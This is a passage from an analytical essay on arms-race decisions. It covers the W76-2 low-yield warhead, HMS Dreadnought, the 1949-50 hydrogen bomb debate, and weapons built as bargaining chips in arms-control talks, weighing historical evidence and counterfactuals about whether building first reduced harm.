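A second objection is that Russia could not tell whether a missile in flight carried a W76-2 or a larger warhead, because the same submarines also carry warheads of 90 and 455 kilotons. Russian leaders would have to decide, in the middle of a war, that one or two Tridents were not the start of a much larger attack. A single missile would not look like an attempt to destroy all of Russia's forces, but the federation thought the risk so great that no president would approve such a launch against Russia. If Russian leaders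 also believe that no president would approve it, the W76-2 adds little to deterrence.

The federation also objected that American officials treated Russian low-yield weapons as lowering the threshold for nuclear use and American ones as raising it. Both claims could be true, because American low-yield weapons could make Russia more cautious by removing its hope of an unanswered strike. But a Russian official could defend Russia's low-yield weapons in the same way, much as a Russian officer could have defended a railway to Seistan.

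In March 2017 General John Hyten, who commanded American nuclear forces, said he was comfortable with the flexible options he already had. A year later he told Congress he strongly agreed with the need for a low-yield weapon. He may have learned something from the policy review, or he may have gone along with its conclusion.

Opponents in Congress failed to stop the W76-2, a weaker version of an existing warhead, partly because it was cheap. Engineers made it by modifying the stronger version so that only the first, smaller stage would explode, just as production of the stronger version was ending.

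Some later supporters have discussed using these weapons in war as well as for deterrence. The Heritage Foundation (2025) described regional conflicts in which the United States could use precise, low-yield weapons, and cited theorists who thought a limited nuclear war could be rational. Critics of low-yield weapons fear that leaders will come to believe this too.

### What evidence could decide?

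Only one country has used nuclear weapons in war, and no other country had any at the time (Popular Science, *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*). Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, therefore had people play an online wargame. Three players competed for resources and territory over up to five rounds, and two of them had nuclear weapons. In 209 games, those two had only high-yield weapons, which destroyed six spaces on the map. In another 216, they also had low-yield weapons, which destroyed one space, and electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disabled infrastructure.

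Reddie and Goldblum also asked 208 people to advise the leader of an imaginary country through three crises. The table below gives approximate percentages, converted from the odds in their results.

| | High-yield weapons only | Low-yield and pulse weapons too |
|---|---|---|
| **Games in which someone used a nuclear weapon** | 73% | 73% |
| **The same, leaving out the final round** | 61% | 66% |
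| **Survey: recommended nuclear use** | 33% | 64% |
| **Survey: ranked nuclear use first** | 9% | 15% |
| **Survey: recommended high-yield use** | 33% | 20% |

Neither difference in the games was statistically significant. In the survey, the extra weapons significantly increased the share of respondents who recommended any nuclear use but reduced the share who recommended high-yield use. The increase in respondents who ranked nuclear use first was not significant.

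The survey supports both the critics' fear that people will use low-yield weapons more readily and the hope that leaders would use them in place of worse ones. But respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with the extra weapons had more nuclear options to choose from, which may explain part of the rise.

The games leave open whether low-yield weapons change the likelihood of nuclear use. By the usual statistical standard, the weapons could have done anything from reducing the share of games with nuclear use by about 9 percentage points to raising it by about 8. Players also used nuclear weapons in almost three quarters of games, so they were far less cautious than real governments have been.

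Neither experiment tested the official argument for the W76-2. Reddie and Goldblum compared cases in which both sides had low-yield weapons with cases in which neither did. Rood's claim was about a rival who has such weapons and thinks the other side has no good reply. Researchers could test it by giving low-yield weapons to one player, then to both, and seeing whether the first player attacks less often. Officials with experience of nuclear planning would make better subjects than members of the public.

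Russian records would be even better evidence, because they could show whether Russian planners ever expected the United States not to respond, and whether they changed their minds after the W76-2 went to sea. The Federation of American Scientists found no firm evidence that the yield of American weapons affects such decisions.

A few years without nuclear use would be weak evidence on whether a new weapon had raised the risk. Suppose the weapon doubles the yearly chance of nuclear use from 1 to 2 per cent. Seven years without nuclear use would still be 87 per cent likely, compared with 93 per cent without the weapon.

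For now, the critics have some experimental support for their claim that people find low-yield weapons easier to use. The official argument depends on the more specific claim that a low-yield missile would deter Russia when everything else the United States had did not, and nobody has shown this.

### HMS Dreadnought

Admiral John Fisher, who became head of the Royal Navy in 1904, chose the stronger version. HMS Dreadnought, completed in December 1906, was the first battleship in service with a main armament of only big guns. It had twice the firepower of earlier battleships and was two and a half knots faster, according to History of War's *HMS Dreadnought*. A weaker version was available in the Lord Nelson class, which Britain was already building with four 12-inch guns and ten smaller ones per ship.

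Fisher believed that the United States, Russia and Japan were planning ships with only big guns, and he wanted Britain to stay ahead. An online history, *HMS Dreadnought*, notes that the Royal Navy had usually avoided sudden changes in design because it had the most to lose if its huge fleet became obsolete.

His forecast was much better than the forecasts of a German atomic bomb or a missile gap. The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* describes how American and Japanese designers had begun thinking about such ships in 1904. Japan began building the Satsuma in 1905 and planned to give it twelve 12-inch guns, but a shortage of gun barrels forced it to replace most of them with smaller guns. The United States began building the South Carolina, with eight 12-inch guns, in December 1906.

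Britain's main naval rival in the years that followed was a different country, Germany, and the new type of ship gave it a chance to catch up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Britain has 40 old battleships and Germany has 20. If each builds five more of the old type, Britain's lead is 45 to 25, or 1.8 to 1. If each instead builds five new ships, each worth four old ones, the lead shrinks to 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. To keep its original lead of two to one, Britain has to build ten new ships to Germany's five.

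Fisher's critics accused him of making Britain's lead in older battleships worthless in this way. According to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016), a new naval race with Germany began in 1906, but Britain never lost its lead. When war broke out in 1914, it had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (the faster ships that followed dreadnoughts), more than Germany. According to Navy General Board, the American historian Arthur Marder asked in his early work whether HMS Dreadnought was a blunder or a stroke of genius, and came to judge it favourably.

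The critics' complaint that the Dreadnought took away much of the value of Britain's older fleet is weaker if another navy would soon have built such a ship anyway. But Fisher might have been able to wait. Britain built the Dreadnought in about 14 months, so it could have prepared a design, started building after the Americans did and probably still finished first. Its older ships would have kept their value a little longer. The main risk was Japan, which might have launched a true all-big-gun ship earlier if it had found enough gun barrels.

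Ross argues in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that both sides in this debate misunderstand the ship's purpose. He describes the ship as a "technology demonstrator" for a fleet of submarines and fast armoured cruisers that Fisher hoped would make battleships obsolete. The 1905–06 building programme gives this some support, since it included three armoured cruisers and only one battleship. If Ross is right, Fisher lost control of how others understood his ship. By 1914 all the major navies measured their strength in dreadnoughts and battlecruisers.

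These verdicts are about British power, not harm to everyone. Britain kept its lead but had to spend heavily on a new kind of ship, and the more even start probably made racing more attractive to Germany. Germany would have had a similar chance once the Americans or Japanese built such ships, so Fisher may have brought this stage of the race forward by only a year or two. Other countries' plans were a good reason for Britain to be ready to build a dreadnought, but a weaker reason to build one first.

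## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949 and 1950

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States faced a choice much like Fisher's. It could try to build a far more powerful weapon first, or improve the weapons it had and be ready to respond. American officials debated this in secret for about four months. Many of their papers are now public, along with some Soviet ones, so we can compare what each side predicted with what happened.

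### Fission, boosting and fusion

The atomic bombs dropped on Japan worked by fission. A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear weapon, also gets energy from fusion, the joining of light atoms. Its fuel includes deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and often tritium, a still heavier one. This fuel must be extremely hot to fuse, so designers use a fission bomb to ignite it.

*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes several ways of combining fission and fusion. In a boosted bomb, a little deuterium and tritium gas enters the hollow core of a fission bomb as it goes off. The gas fuses and releases neutrons, which split more of the plutonium, so the same core gives a bigger explosion. A layered bomb surrounds a fission core with shells of uranium and fusion fuel, and chemical explosives compress the whole mass at once. This design gets more energy from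 fusion than boosting does, but a very powerful layered bomb would be too big for an aircraft to carry.

The "Super" that American officials were debating in 1949 was an older idea of the physicist Edward Teller's. He wanted to use a fission bomb to ignite part of a cylinder of liquid deuterium and let the reaction spread through the rest. Nobody had yet worked out the two-stage design that all modern hydrogen bombs use, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel. Designers can make a two-stage bomb almost as powerful as they like.

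### The committee's advice

The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American nuclear weapons programme. On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, called for work on the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, to match the effort that had produced the atomic bomb if necessary. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October.

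The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop the Super. Its members gave a determined programme a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs, and could see no limit to the damage it might do if it were delivered by ship instead of aircraft. They thought using it would inevitably kill huge numbers of civilians. A smaller Super was possible, but they saw no chance that it would be an economical alternative to fission bombs.

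The Super was the only nuclear weapon that the committee opposed. As a weaker alternative, it recommended that the United States study how to produce more uranium and plutonium, work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continue with boosted bombs if a test planned for 1951 went well. The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, stressed this part of the report in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975).

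The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted it to renounce the Super whatever the Soviet Union did, and hoped this would set an example. To the objection that the Russians might build it anyway, they replied that an American programme would not deter them, and that if the Russians ever used a Super, America's many atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return.

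The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they tied American restraint to a proposal that other nations also pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test without inspectors. If a country broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

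Both groups therefore rejected the premise that a Soviet monopoly would be much worse than shared possession. The majority's figures give some support to this position. Its members expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but to devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the bomb's yield, so a bomb with 1,000 times the yield destroys about 100 times the area. Several smaller bombs can therefore destroy as much area as one large bomb whose yield is greater than their combined yield.

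### The case for going ahead

Teller, Strauss and their allies answered that the Soviet Union was bound to build a hydrogen bomb sooner or later. By York's account, they thought that abstaining would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They also saw no moral difference between developing the Super and developing any other weapon.

McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had made the best case for going ahead. They told President Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have thermonuclear weapons if the United States did not, and that holding back would not stop others from building them. They wanted a determined programme, though not a crash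 one.

The commission itself split three to two against the Super. Truman asked for advice from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, who opposed the Super. Acheson could not understand why Oppenheimer and Conant expected the Soviet Union to follow an American example. Bundy notes that neither man ever gave a solid reason for this hope.

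On 31 January 1950, the three officials brought Truman a recommendation to proceed. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They nodded, and he said that in that case he had no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman announced the decision the same day and secretly ordered an all-out effort in March.

Truman had asked only whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb. He apparently didn't ask whether it was trying to, whether it might accept an agreement, or how much danger the United States would be in if the Soviet Union succeeded first. The committee had addressed the last question in October, but Truman did not read the analysis that came with the officials' recommendation.

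Many people later connected the decision with Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and passed its secrets to Moscow. Fuchs gave the British a written confession four days before Truman's announcement. Bundy thinks the confession came too late to affect the January decision. But *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) says that Fuchs's spying definitely influenced the March order.

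Truman had committed the country to a hydrogen bomb design, the Super, that would not work. Within months, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others showed that it would need enormous amounts of tritium and that, even then, the reaction would probably die out. A reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs, so building the Super could have left the United States with far fewer atomic bombs. The programme recovered in early 1951, when Ulam and Teller came up with the two-stage design.

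### The tests

The next table lists the main tests that followed. The last column gives the area each bomb could devastate, estimated with the two-thirds rule, as a multiple of the area for the large American fission bomb.

| Date | Country | Type of bomb | Yield | Relative area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Two-stage ("Mike") | 10 megatons | 7.4 |
| November 1952 | United States | Fission ("King") | 500 kilotons | 1 |
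| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Layered | 400 kilotons | 0.9 |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Two-stage ("Bravo") | 15 megatons | 9.7 |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | Two-stage | 1.6 megatons | 2.2 |

Hans Bethe, a physicist who opposed the Super but later worked on it, had originally proposed King as a substitute. King was about as powerful as the Soviet layered bomb, and about seven Kings could have devastated the same area as Mike. This comparison leaves out fallout, which was a serious problem with Bravo. History News Network reports that Bravo was more powerful and spread more fallout than its designers expected, and that people living on atolls downwind had to leave their homes.

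Mike weighed about 80 tons and was not a usable weapon, so the Soviet Union was the first to test an air-droppable bomb that contained some thermonuclear fuel. American scientists usually deny that this layered bomb was a true hydrogen bomb, because they could not see how to make it much more powerful. Wellerstein and Geist think this was too dismissive. Soviet designers planned a more powerful version with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons, and it was ready to test by August 1955. They abandoned it after the two-stage bomb worked.

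### Could the United States have waited?

York tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and still tested its layered bomb in August 1953. By then the United States would already have had its 500-kiloton fission bomb. It might have had the bomb even before November 1952, when it was actually tested, because the timing of that test had depended on the Mike test.

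York thought American scientists would have quickly recognised that the Soviet bomb was partly thermonuclear, and that the government would have started a crash programme in response. Truman's programme had taken a little under three years to produce Mike, so a similar one starting in August 1953 would have succeeded by April 1956. York expected it to go somewhat faster, because computers had improved and the tests of boosted bombs would have provided useful data.

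| | What happened | York's worst plausible case | York's most probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First American two-stage bomb** | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| **First Soviet two-stage bomb** | November 1955 | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst plausible case, the two countries would have tested two-stage bombs within a few months of each other. York argued that this gap would have mattered little, because it usually takes years to turn a successful test into a large arsenal, and the United States could produce weapons faster. He thought the Soviet bomb would most probably have come later, because its designers would not have learned from the Mike test that a much better design existed.

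York's dates depend on the United States finding the two-stage design as quickly as it did. Bethe thought the discovery had been largely accidental. Teller and Ulam made it while preparing for a 1951 thermonuclear test that the United States had added because of the first Soviet atomic bomb, and a government that had renounced the Super might not have held this test. But Teller testified in 1954 that the discovery had not been particularly difficult. If he was right, the United States could have caught up quickly after 1953, which supports York's case for waiting. If Bethe was right, both countries might have taken much longer, but there was also a chance that only the Soviet Union would find the design.

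The larger layered bomb also complicates York's most probable case, because the Soviet Union might have tested a 1.8-megaton version in 1955 even without the two-stage design. By the two-thirds rule, it would have devastated a little over twice as much area as the American fission bomb. But it was expensive to make, and the United States had more than ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union in 1955. To show that waiting would have been disastrous, Strauss and Teller would have had to explain why this arsenal could not deter the Soviet Union from using a few larger bombs.

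Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought it ignored politics. He argued that any president who had unilaterally renounced the weapon would have suffered badly in domestic politics if the Soviet Union had then appeared to pull ahead, as it would have in August 1953. This explains Truman's decision well, but it doesn't show that waiting would have made the country less safe. Voters might, however, have replaced Truman with someone who started a more frantic programme.

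York saw one possible benefit in waiting that did not depend on Stalin. If the two-stage design had been delayed until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, they might have agreed to control it. He put the chance of this well below 50 per cent. Even at a 10 per cent chance, waiting would have been worthwhile if the benefit of success was more than nine times the harm from failure, and in York's account that harm was small.

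### What would Stalin have done?

Andrei Sakharov, who designed the layered bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, thought American restraint would have failed. In a 1989 passage translated in Gorelik (2020), *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, he wrote that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the nuclear project, already understood what the new weapon could do and would not have given it up. He thought they would have taken any American pause for a trick or for "a manifestation of stupidity or weakness", and that either way they would have avoided the trap and exploited the enemy's mistake.

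The dates support him. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the Soviet government assigned the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Sakharov, to work on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, nineteen months before Truman's decision. Another group had been studying the subject since 1946. By late 1948 the Soviet Union was pursuing two designs, one of them based on American ideas that Fuchs had passed on.

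Sakharov knew the Soviet project far better than any American did, but he had less insight into its leaders' thinking than into the project itself. In March 1949 Beria refused to let even Tamm see the reports from Soviet spies. Sakharov was also recalling the period forty years later. His judgement was about Stalin and Beria, but Stalin died in March 1953, before either country could have put a two-stage bomb into service.

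According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Soviet leaders took the detail in Fuchs's reports as proof of an intensive American effort and expanded their own. In fact, the Super had never had a high priority in the United States before 1950. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, concludes from Russian archives that Fuchs's information, Truman's decision, and the Mike and Bravo tests all made the Soviet effort more urgent.

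There is therefore strong evidence that the Soviet Union would have kept working on a hydrogen bomb in 1950 if the United States had abstained, and fairly strong evidence that it would have worked less urgently. Under the test for harm, the chance that the rival would build was high either way, which counts against the majority's hope of setting an example. Soviet leaders who inferred a crash programme from Fuchs's reports would probably also have suspected that the United States was hiding a programme if it renounced the bomb, as many Soviet officials did after Nixon gave up biological weapons.

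But Sakharov's testimony does not contradict York's counterfactual, because York had already assumed that the Soviet Union would ignore American restraint. York argued that the United States could have waited safely anyway, which depends on the size of the American arsenal and how quickly the United States could have caught up. Sakharov said that Stalin would have exploited American weakness, but he doesn't explain in that passage what Stalin could have gained from a few large bombs against a much bigger fission arsenal. Gorelik thinks the history shows that Teller judged the situation better than most of his colleagues. That is a fair judgment about Soviet intentions, but it doesn't settle whether the United States had to build first.

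### Did Mike's fallout help the Soviet Union?

Some scientists believed that the United States had revealed the two-stage design by testing it. In a two-stage bomb, strong compression packs neutrons so tightly that heavy atoms absorb many of them at once and turn into unusual isotopes. Scientists found two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in the debris from the Mike test. A skilled team that collected the fallout could have inferred that something had compressed the fuel far more than chemical explosives could, which Bethe called "the key to the whole business."

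Hirsch and Mathews argued that the Soviet Union may have learned the design by analysing debris from the Mike test. Bethe told them this was probably true, though he could not prove it. He thought it would have taken about three years to analyse the debris and build a bomb, which was the time between Mike and the Soviet two-stage test. He also said British scientists had told him they learned the key idea from Soviet fallout that the United States had given them.

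Later Russian evidence goes against the claim that Soviet designers learned the two-stage idea from Mike's fallout. Holloway reports that German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons scientist with access to closed archives, found evidence that the designers learned nothing of interest from Mike. They kept working on a version of the failed Super until early 1954, more than a year after Mike, and came up with the two-stage idea only in the following months. This delay would be hard to explain if they had learned the idea from the fallout in 1952. Wellerstein and Geist suggest that the designers instead got there through their work on the layered bomb, which had already made them think about compression. An early sketch of the Soviet two-stage bomb shows an atomic bomb in a box with a layered bomb.

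York's most probable case is weaker, though not refuted, if Soviet designers learned nothing from the fallout. The explosion itself still showed them that a ten-megaton bomb was possible, but their slow progress in 1953 suggests that this knowledge alone did not help them much.

### The test ban that nobody proposed

Bundy thought that Truman chose correctly between the options his advisers gave him, but that they had left out a better one. The United States could have proposed that neither country test a thermonuclear weapon. Both could have continued their theoretical work, which would have addressed Truman's worry about falling behind. Neither would have had to admit inspectors, because each could detect the other's tests from a distance. And since no one could be sure that such a bomb worked without testing it, a ban on tests would have come close to banning the weapon itself.

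Fermi and Rabi had suggested most of this in October 1949. Bundy found no record of anyone asking them to develop the idea, and there is no evidence that Acheson studied it. Secrecy kept other experts out of the debate. Bundy also blamed the hostility between the two camps, which may have kept Oppenheimer from looking for a compromise. As late as 21 October, Oppenheimer said the United States would have to explore the Super, but less than ten days later he opposed developing it at all.

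A ban would have needed a clear line between the boosted bombs the committee favoured and the thermonuclear tests it wanted to prevent, and the Soviet layered bomb would have fallen close to that line. A government could also have prepared a bomb in secret and tested it without warning. But York's dates suggest that the other side would not have been far behind, especially if it had kept up its theoretical work.

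Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have agreed to a ban. A ban would have preserved America's large lead in fission weapons, which gave Stalin a reason to refuse, but it would also have protected Soviet cities from weapons that the United States might get first. Sakharov's remarks about American pauses don't settle whether Stalin would have agreed, because a ban that each side could check for itself would have required much less trust than a promise.

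In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war, urged Acheson to postpone the Mike test. He believed the test would end the chance of the only agreement he thought possible with the Soviet Union, a ban on further tests. Acheson did not try to change the plan, and nobody took Bush's proposal to Truman. The United States exploded Mike three days before the presidential election. Nobody in Washington knew it then, but the Soviet Union would not test a two-stage bomb for another three years, so the United States could have spent several months seeking an agreement and still been ahead.

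## Building in order to bargain

A state without a weapon programme has little to offer in return for a rival stopping its own. Defenders of joining an arms race therefore sometimes argue that only a state in the race can negotiate limits on it. If they are right, building a weapon can reduce harm even when the builder has no military need for it.

A bargaining chip is a weapon programme that a government pursues at least partly to trade it away. Scholars were writing about the practice by the 1970s, including Hayes (1974) in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race* and Bresler and Gray (1977) in *The bargaining chip and SALT*. SALT stands for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969.

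### How a bargaining chip works

Building a weapon can make a rival more willing to ban it, because without a treaty the rival would face that weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union has 300 missiles of some type and the United States has none. If a treaty banned them, the Soviet Union would give up 300 missiles and get nothing in return. But if the United States is about to deploy 300 of its own, the same treaty would also prevent those missiles from being aimed at the Soviet Union.

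Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?*, finds this logic in the superpowers' attitudes to a nuclear freeze. In 1967, when the United States had more nuclear weapons, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze. The Soviet Union, which was catching up, refused. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union was ahead and supported a freeze, while President Ronald Reagan, who was building up American forces, opposed one. Cooper, a former Pentagon official who worked on arms control, concludes that rivals negotiate seriously only when neither expects to win the race.

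For a weapon to work as a bargaining chip, the rival has to believe that the builder will go ahead without a treaty and will stop if it gets one. Woolf (2020) objects in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* that a government can't show firm commitment to a weapon and also treat it as expendable. A government can avoid the contradiction by promising to build unless the rival accepts limits, but it may find that promise hard to keep.

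Hayes argues that a government that builds a weapon to bargain with may no longer be willing to give it up by the time its rival is ready to trade. To make the threat credible, the government has to fund the weapon, test it and tell the public that the country needs it. Careers and contracts come to depend on the programme, and some of the people who hear the arguments for it start to believe them. Hayes thinks this is how the United States lost its chance to negotiate a ban on MIRVs.

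A bargaining chip can also make the rival build more. The rival may see the programme as proof of hostile intent, or it may start its own programme to trade away. Hayes thought the second response especially likely when both sides insist on equality, because a side that trades a real weapon for a mere chip ends up behind.

The invented example used earlier can show how likely a treaty has to be for joining to do less expected harm than abstaining. If our programme raises the rival's chance of building from 30 to 90 per cent, abstaining has an expected harm of 30 and joining has an expected harm of 38. Suppose joining has a chance *t* of leading quickly to a treaty that leaves neither side with the weapon. The expected harm of joining is then 38(1 − *t*), which is less than 30 if *t* is above 21 per cent. But talks might also have succeeded without our programme. If they had a 10 per cent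 chance, the expected harm of abstaining is 27, and *t* has to be above 29 per cent.

A treaty that follows a build-up is therefore not enough to justify it. The build-up must have made the treaty much more likely.

### The battleships of 1916

In 1916 the United States began a large programme to build battleships and battlecruisers. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, it abandoned most of the programme in return for limits on other navies. Britain and the United States accepted equal fleets of these ships, and Japan accepted a fleet 60 per cent as large.

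Hayes doubted that any country gave up much. Congress was very unlikely to keep paying for ships at the wartime rate. Britain was short of money, and many of the ships it scrapped were already obsolete. By Hayes's account, Japan accepted a ceiling well above the size of its existing fleet, and it would probably not have reached that ceiling for many years anyway.

Hayes also says that Britain feared an American challenge to its navy, so the programme probably helped persuade Britain to accept a treaty. But the programme also caused that fear, and if the United States had not begun building in 1916, Britain would have had less need of a treaty. The United States had started the programme for military reasons, during a world war. The case is some evidence that a state can trade away a programme it already has, but weaker evidence that a state should start one in order to trade it away.

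The treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, and Japan and the United States were still arguing about those at the London conference of 1930.

### Safeguard

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars and interceptor missiles to shoot down incoming warheads. In 1967 President Johnson proposed that neither superpower build one to defend against the other's long-range missiles. The Soviet Union, which seemed to be ahead in this technology, refused.

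The United States continued with its own missile defense system but kept changing its purpose. Officials first wanted it to protect the whole country from Soviet missiles, then to protect cities from a small Chinese attack. President Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and redirected it to defend missile and bomber bases. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly on an amendment to deny Safeguard funding, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favor.

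When Congress debated Safeguard again in 1970, the administration said it needed the system for the SALT negotiations. Some members replied that research and development would give the negotiators enough to bargain with. Others said the United States would have nothing to trade unless it committed to deployment, and they won. In 1972 the superpowers signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with up to 100 launchers per site. Two years later they reduced this to one site each.

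The Soviet Union at first refused even to discuss limits on missile defence, but it signed a treaty less than five years later, after the United States had pressed ahead. Cooper thinks this sequence is too striking to dismiss. Woolf answers that Soviet leaders probably knew how little support Safeguard had in Congress. They may also have doubted that missile defence was affordable or would work, in which case they might have accepted limits anyway.

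Safeguard could still have been useful in the talks despite its weak support in Congress. A Soviet planner who saw only an even chance that the United States would build a large missile defence still had a reason to make concessions to prevent it. A better alternative explanation is MIRVs, which Cooper himself credits, along with missile defence, with bringing the Soviet Union to an agreement. The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970, and they could overwhelm any defence that the Soviet Union was likely to build. If MIRVs changed Soviet minds, the treaty resulted from a weapon that the United States kept.

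Weak support also made Safeguard easier to give up. In *The bargaining chip theory* (The Christian Science Monitor, December 1982), a participant in the arms talks recalled that supporters had called almost every new strategic weapon of the SALT years a bargaining chip. The United States deployed all of them in quantity except the ABM system, which had faced unusually strong opposition from Congress and the public. A government may therefore be most willing to trade away the weapons it is least likely to build anyway.

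### The missiles in Europe

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe from Soviet territory. NATO had no comparable missile in Europe. Its European members worried that the United States would not answer an attack on them with its long-range missiles, because the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return.

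On 12 December 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy nearly 600 American missiles from 1983, and that the United States would meanwhile seek a treaty to limit such missiles on both sides. Some of the American missiles were Pershing II ballistic missiles, and the rest were ground-launched cruise missiles. The year before, NATO governments had nearly agreed on a similar offer, with the neutron bomb as the bargaining chip. The next table shows what followed the 1979 announcement.

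| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan offers to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union eliminates its own |
| November 1983 | The first American missiles arrive, and the Soviet Union leaves the talks |
| January 1985 | The Soviet Union agrees to new talks |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader, and talks resume |
| October 1986 to June 1987 | Gorbachev moves in stages towards a worldwide ban |
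| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty |

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States destroyed 846 missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many, and each side inspected the other.

American officials whom Cooper interviewed gave the deployment much of the credit. One called it "absolutely essential" and said the Soviet Union had expected NATO to lose its nerve. Woolf gives at least as much credit to Gorbachev, who wanted to reform his country and reduce the burden of the arms race. She points out that before he took power, the Soviet Union had responded to the deployment by walking out of the talks. Cooper replies that the Soviet Union agreed to return two months before Gorbachev became leader, and that the cost of the arms race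 may have helped bring him to power.

The Soviet return to negotiations in January 1985 is good evidence that the deployment had not ended the chance of a treaty. It is weaker evidence that the deployment would have produced one without Gorbachev, because the Soviet Union gave up little by agreeing to talk. Gorbachev made the large concessions in 1986 and 1987. The American officials knew what their own side was doing but had to infer Soviet motives.

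But Gorbachev could hardly have obtained a mutual ban if the United States had had no missiles to give up. He might have reduced the SS-20 force anyway to save money, but his generals would have found a one-sided cut harder to accept. Most plausibly, the American missiles gave him something to gain from a treaty, and his change of policy explains why he accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had rejected.

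NATO had not expected such a complete trade. When it announced the deployment, it said it would need new missiles even if the Soviet Union limited the SS-20. Few people expected the Soviet Union to give up all its SS-20s. According to Cooper, some American officials suspected that the Pentagon official behind the proposed worldwide ban hoped it would wreck the talks.

Until the treaty removed them, the missiles also gave the United States a new ability to attack command posts in Moscow with little warning, which could have made Soviet leaders more willing to fire first in a crisis. There was no war, but a fair calculation of harm has to include the chance of one.

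### The cruise missile

The United States announced a new submarine-launched cruise missile in June 1972, within a month of signing the first SALT agreements. In *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, Huisken (1980) found that the two Pentagon officials chiefly responsible had no clear or convincing military reason for it. Part of its original purpose was to bargain with the Soviet Union, which had apparently refused to discuss its own naval cruise missiles. American officials thought the Soviet Union had little incentive to do so while the United States had nothing comparable.

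A cruise missile flies to its target like a small pilotless aircraft. American engineers had found they could build one 21 inches wide that would look no bigger than a seagull on radar. It could fly less than 200 feet above the ground and correct its course by comparing the terrain with a map in its computer. It flew more than 2,000 miles in tests, and its designers expected it to land within about 300 feet of its target.

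Early 1975 would have been a good time to trade the missile away, because the Soviet Union was clearly worried about it by then and the United States had not yet decided what to use it for. But American officials and NATO allies were beginning to see how useful it could be. Supporters also liked that it would force the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defences. Arms Control Wonk (2010) reprints a 1977 estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion.

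The wish to bargain also helped the programme grow. In December 1974 Pentagon officials considered replacing the Air Force's cruise missile with a version of the Navy's. They kept both, partly because they thought two visible programmes would be useful in SALT.

The missile also damaged trust between the negotiators. In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on the outline of a treaty at Vladivostok. The outline restricted bomber-launched missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. The Soviet Union thought this limit included cruise missiles. The United States said the limit covered only ballistic missiles, although it was not developing any long-range ballistic missile for its bombers. Huisken thinks that the evidence favours the Soviet interpretation, and that Soviet resentment over the dispute did much to delay the treaty.

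In January 1976, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger seems to have provisionally accepted a compromise in Moscow that would have banned sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres and limited air-launched ones to a range of 2,500 kilometres. Critics in Washington, notably in the Defense Department, opposed the deal, and it collapsed. A first-hand account published by the Naval Submarine League describes a White House meeting about an offer to trade away the cruise missile. The head of the meeting asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to reconsider their opposition, but they returned that afternoon still unanimously opposed.

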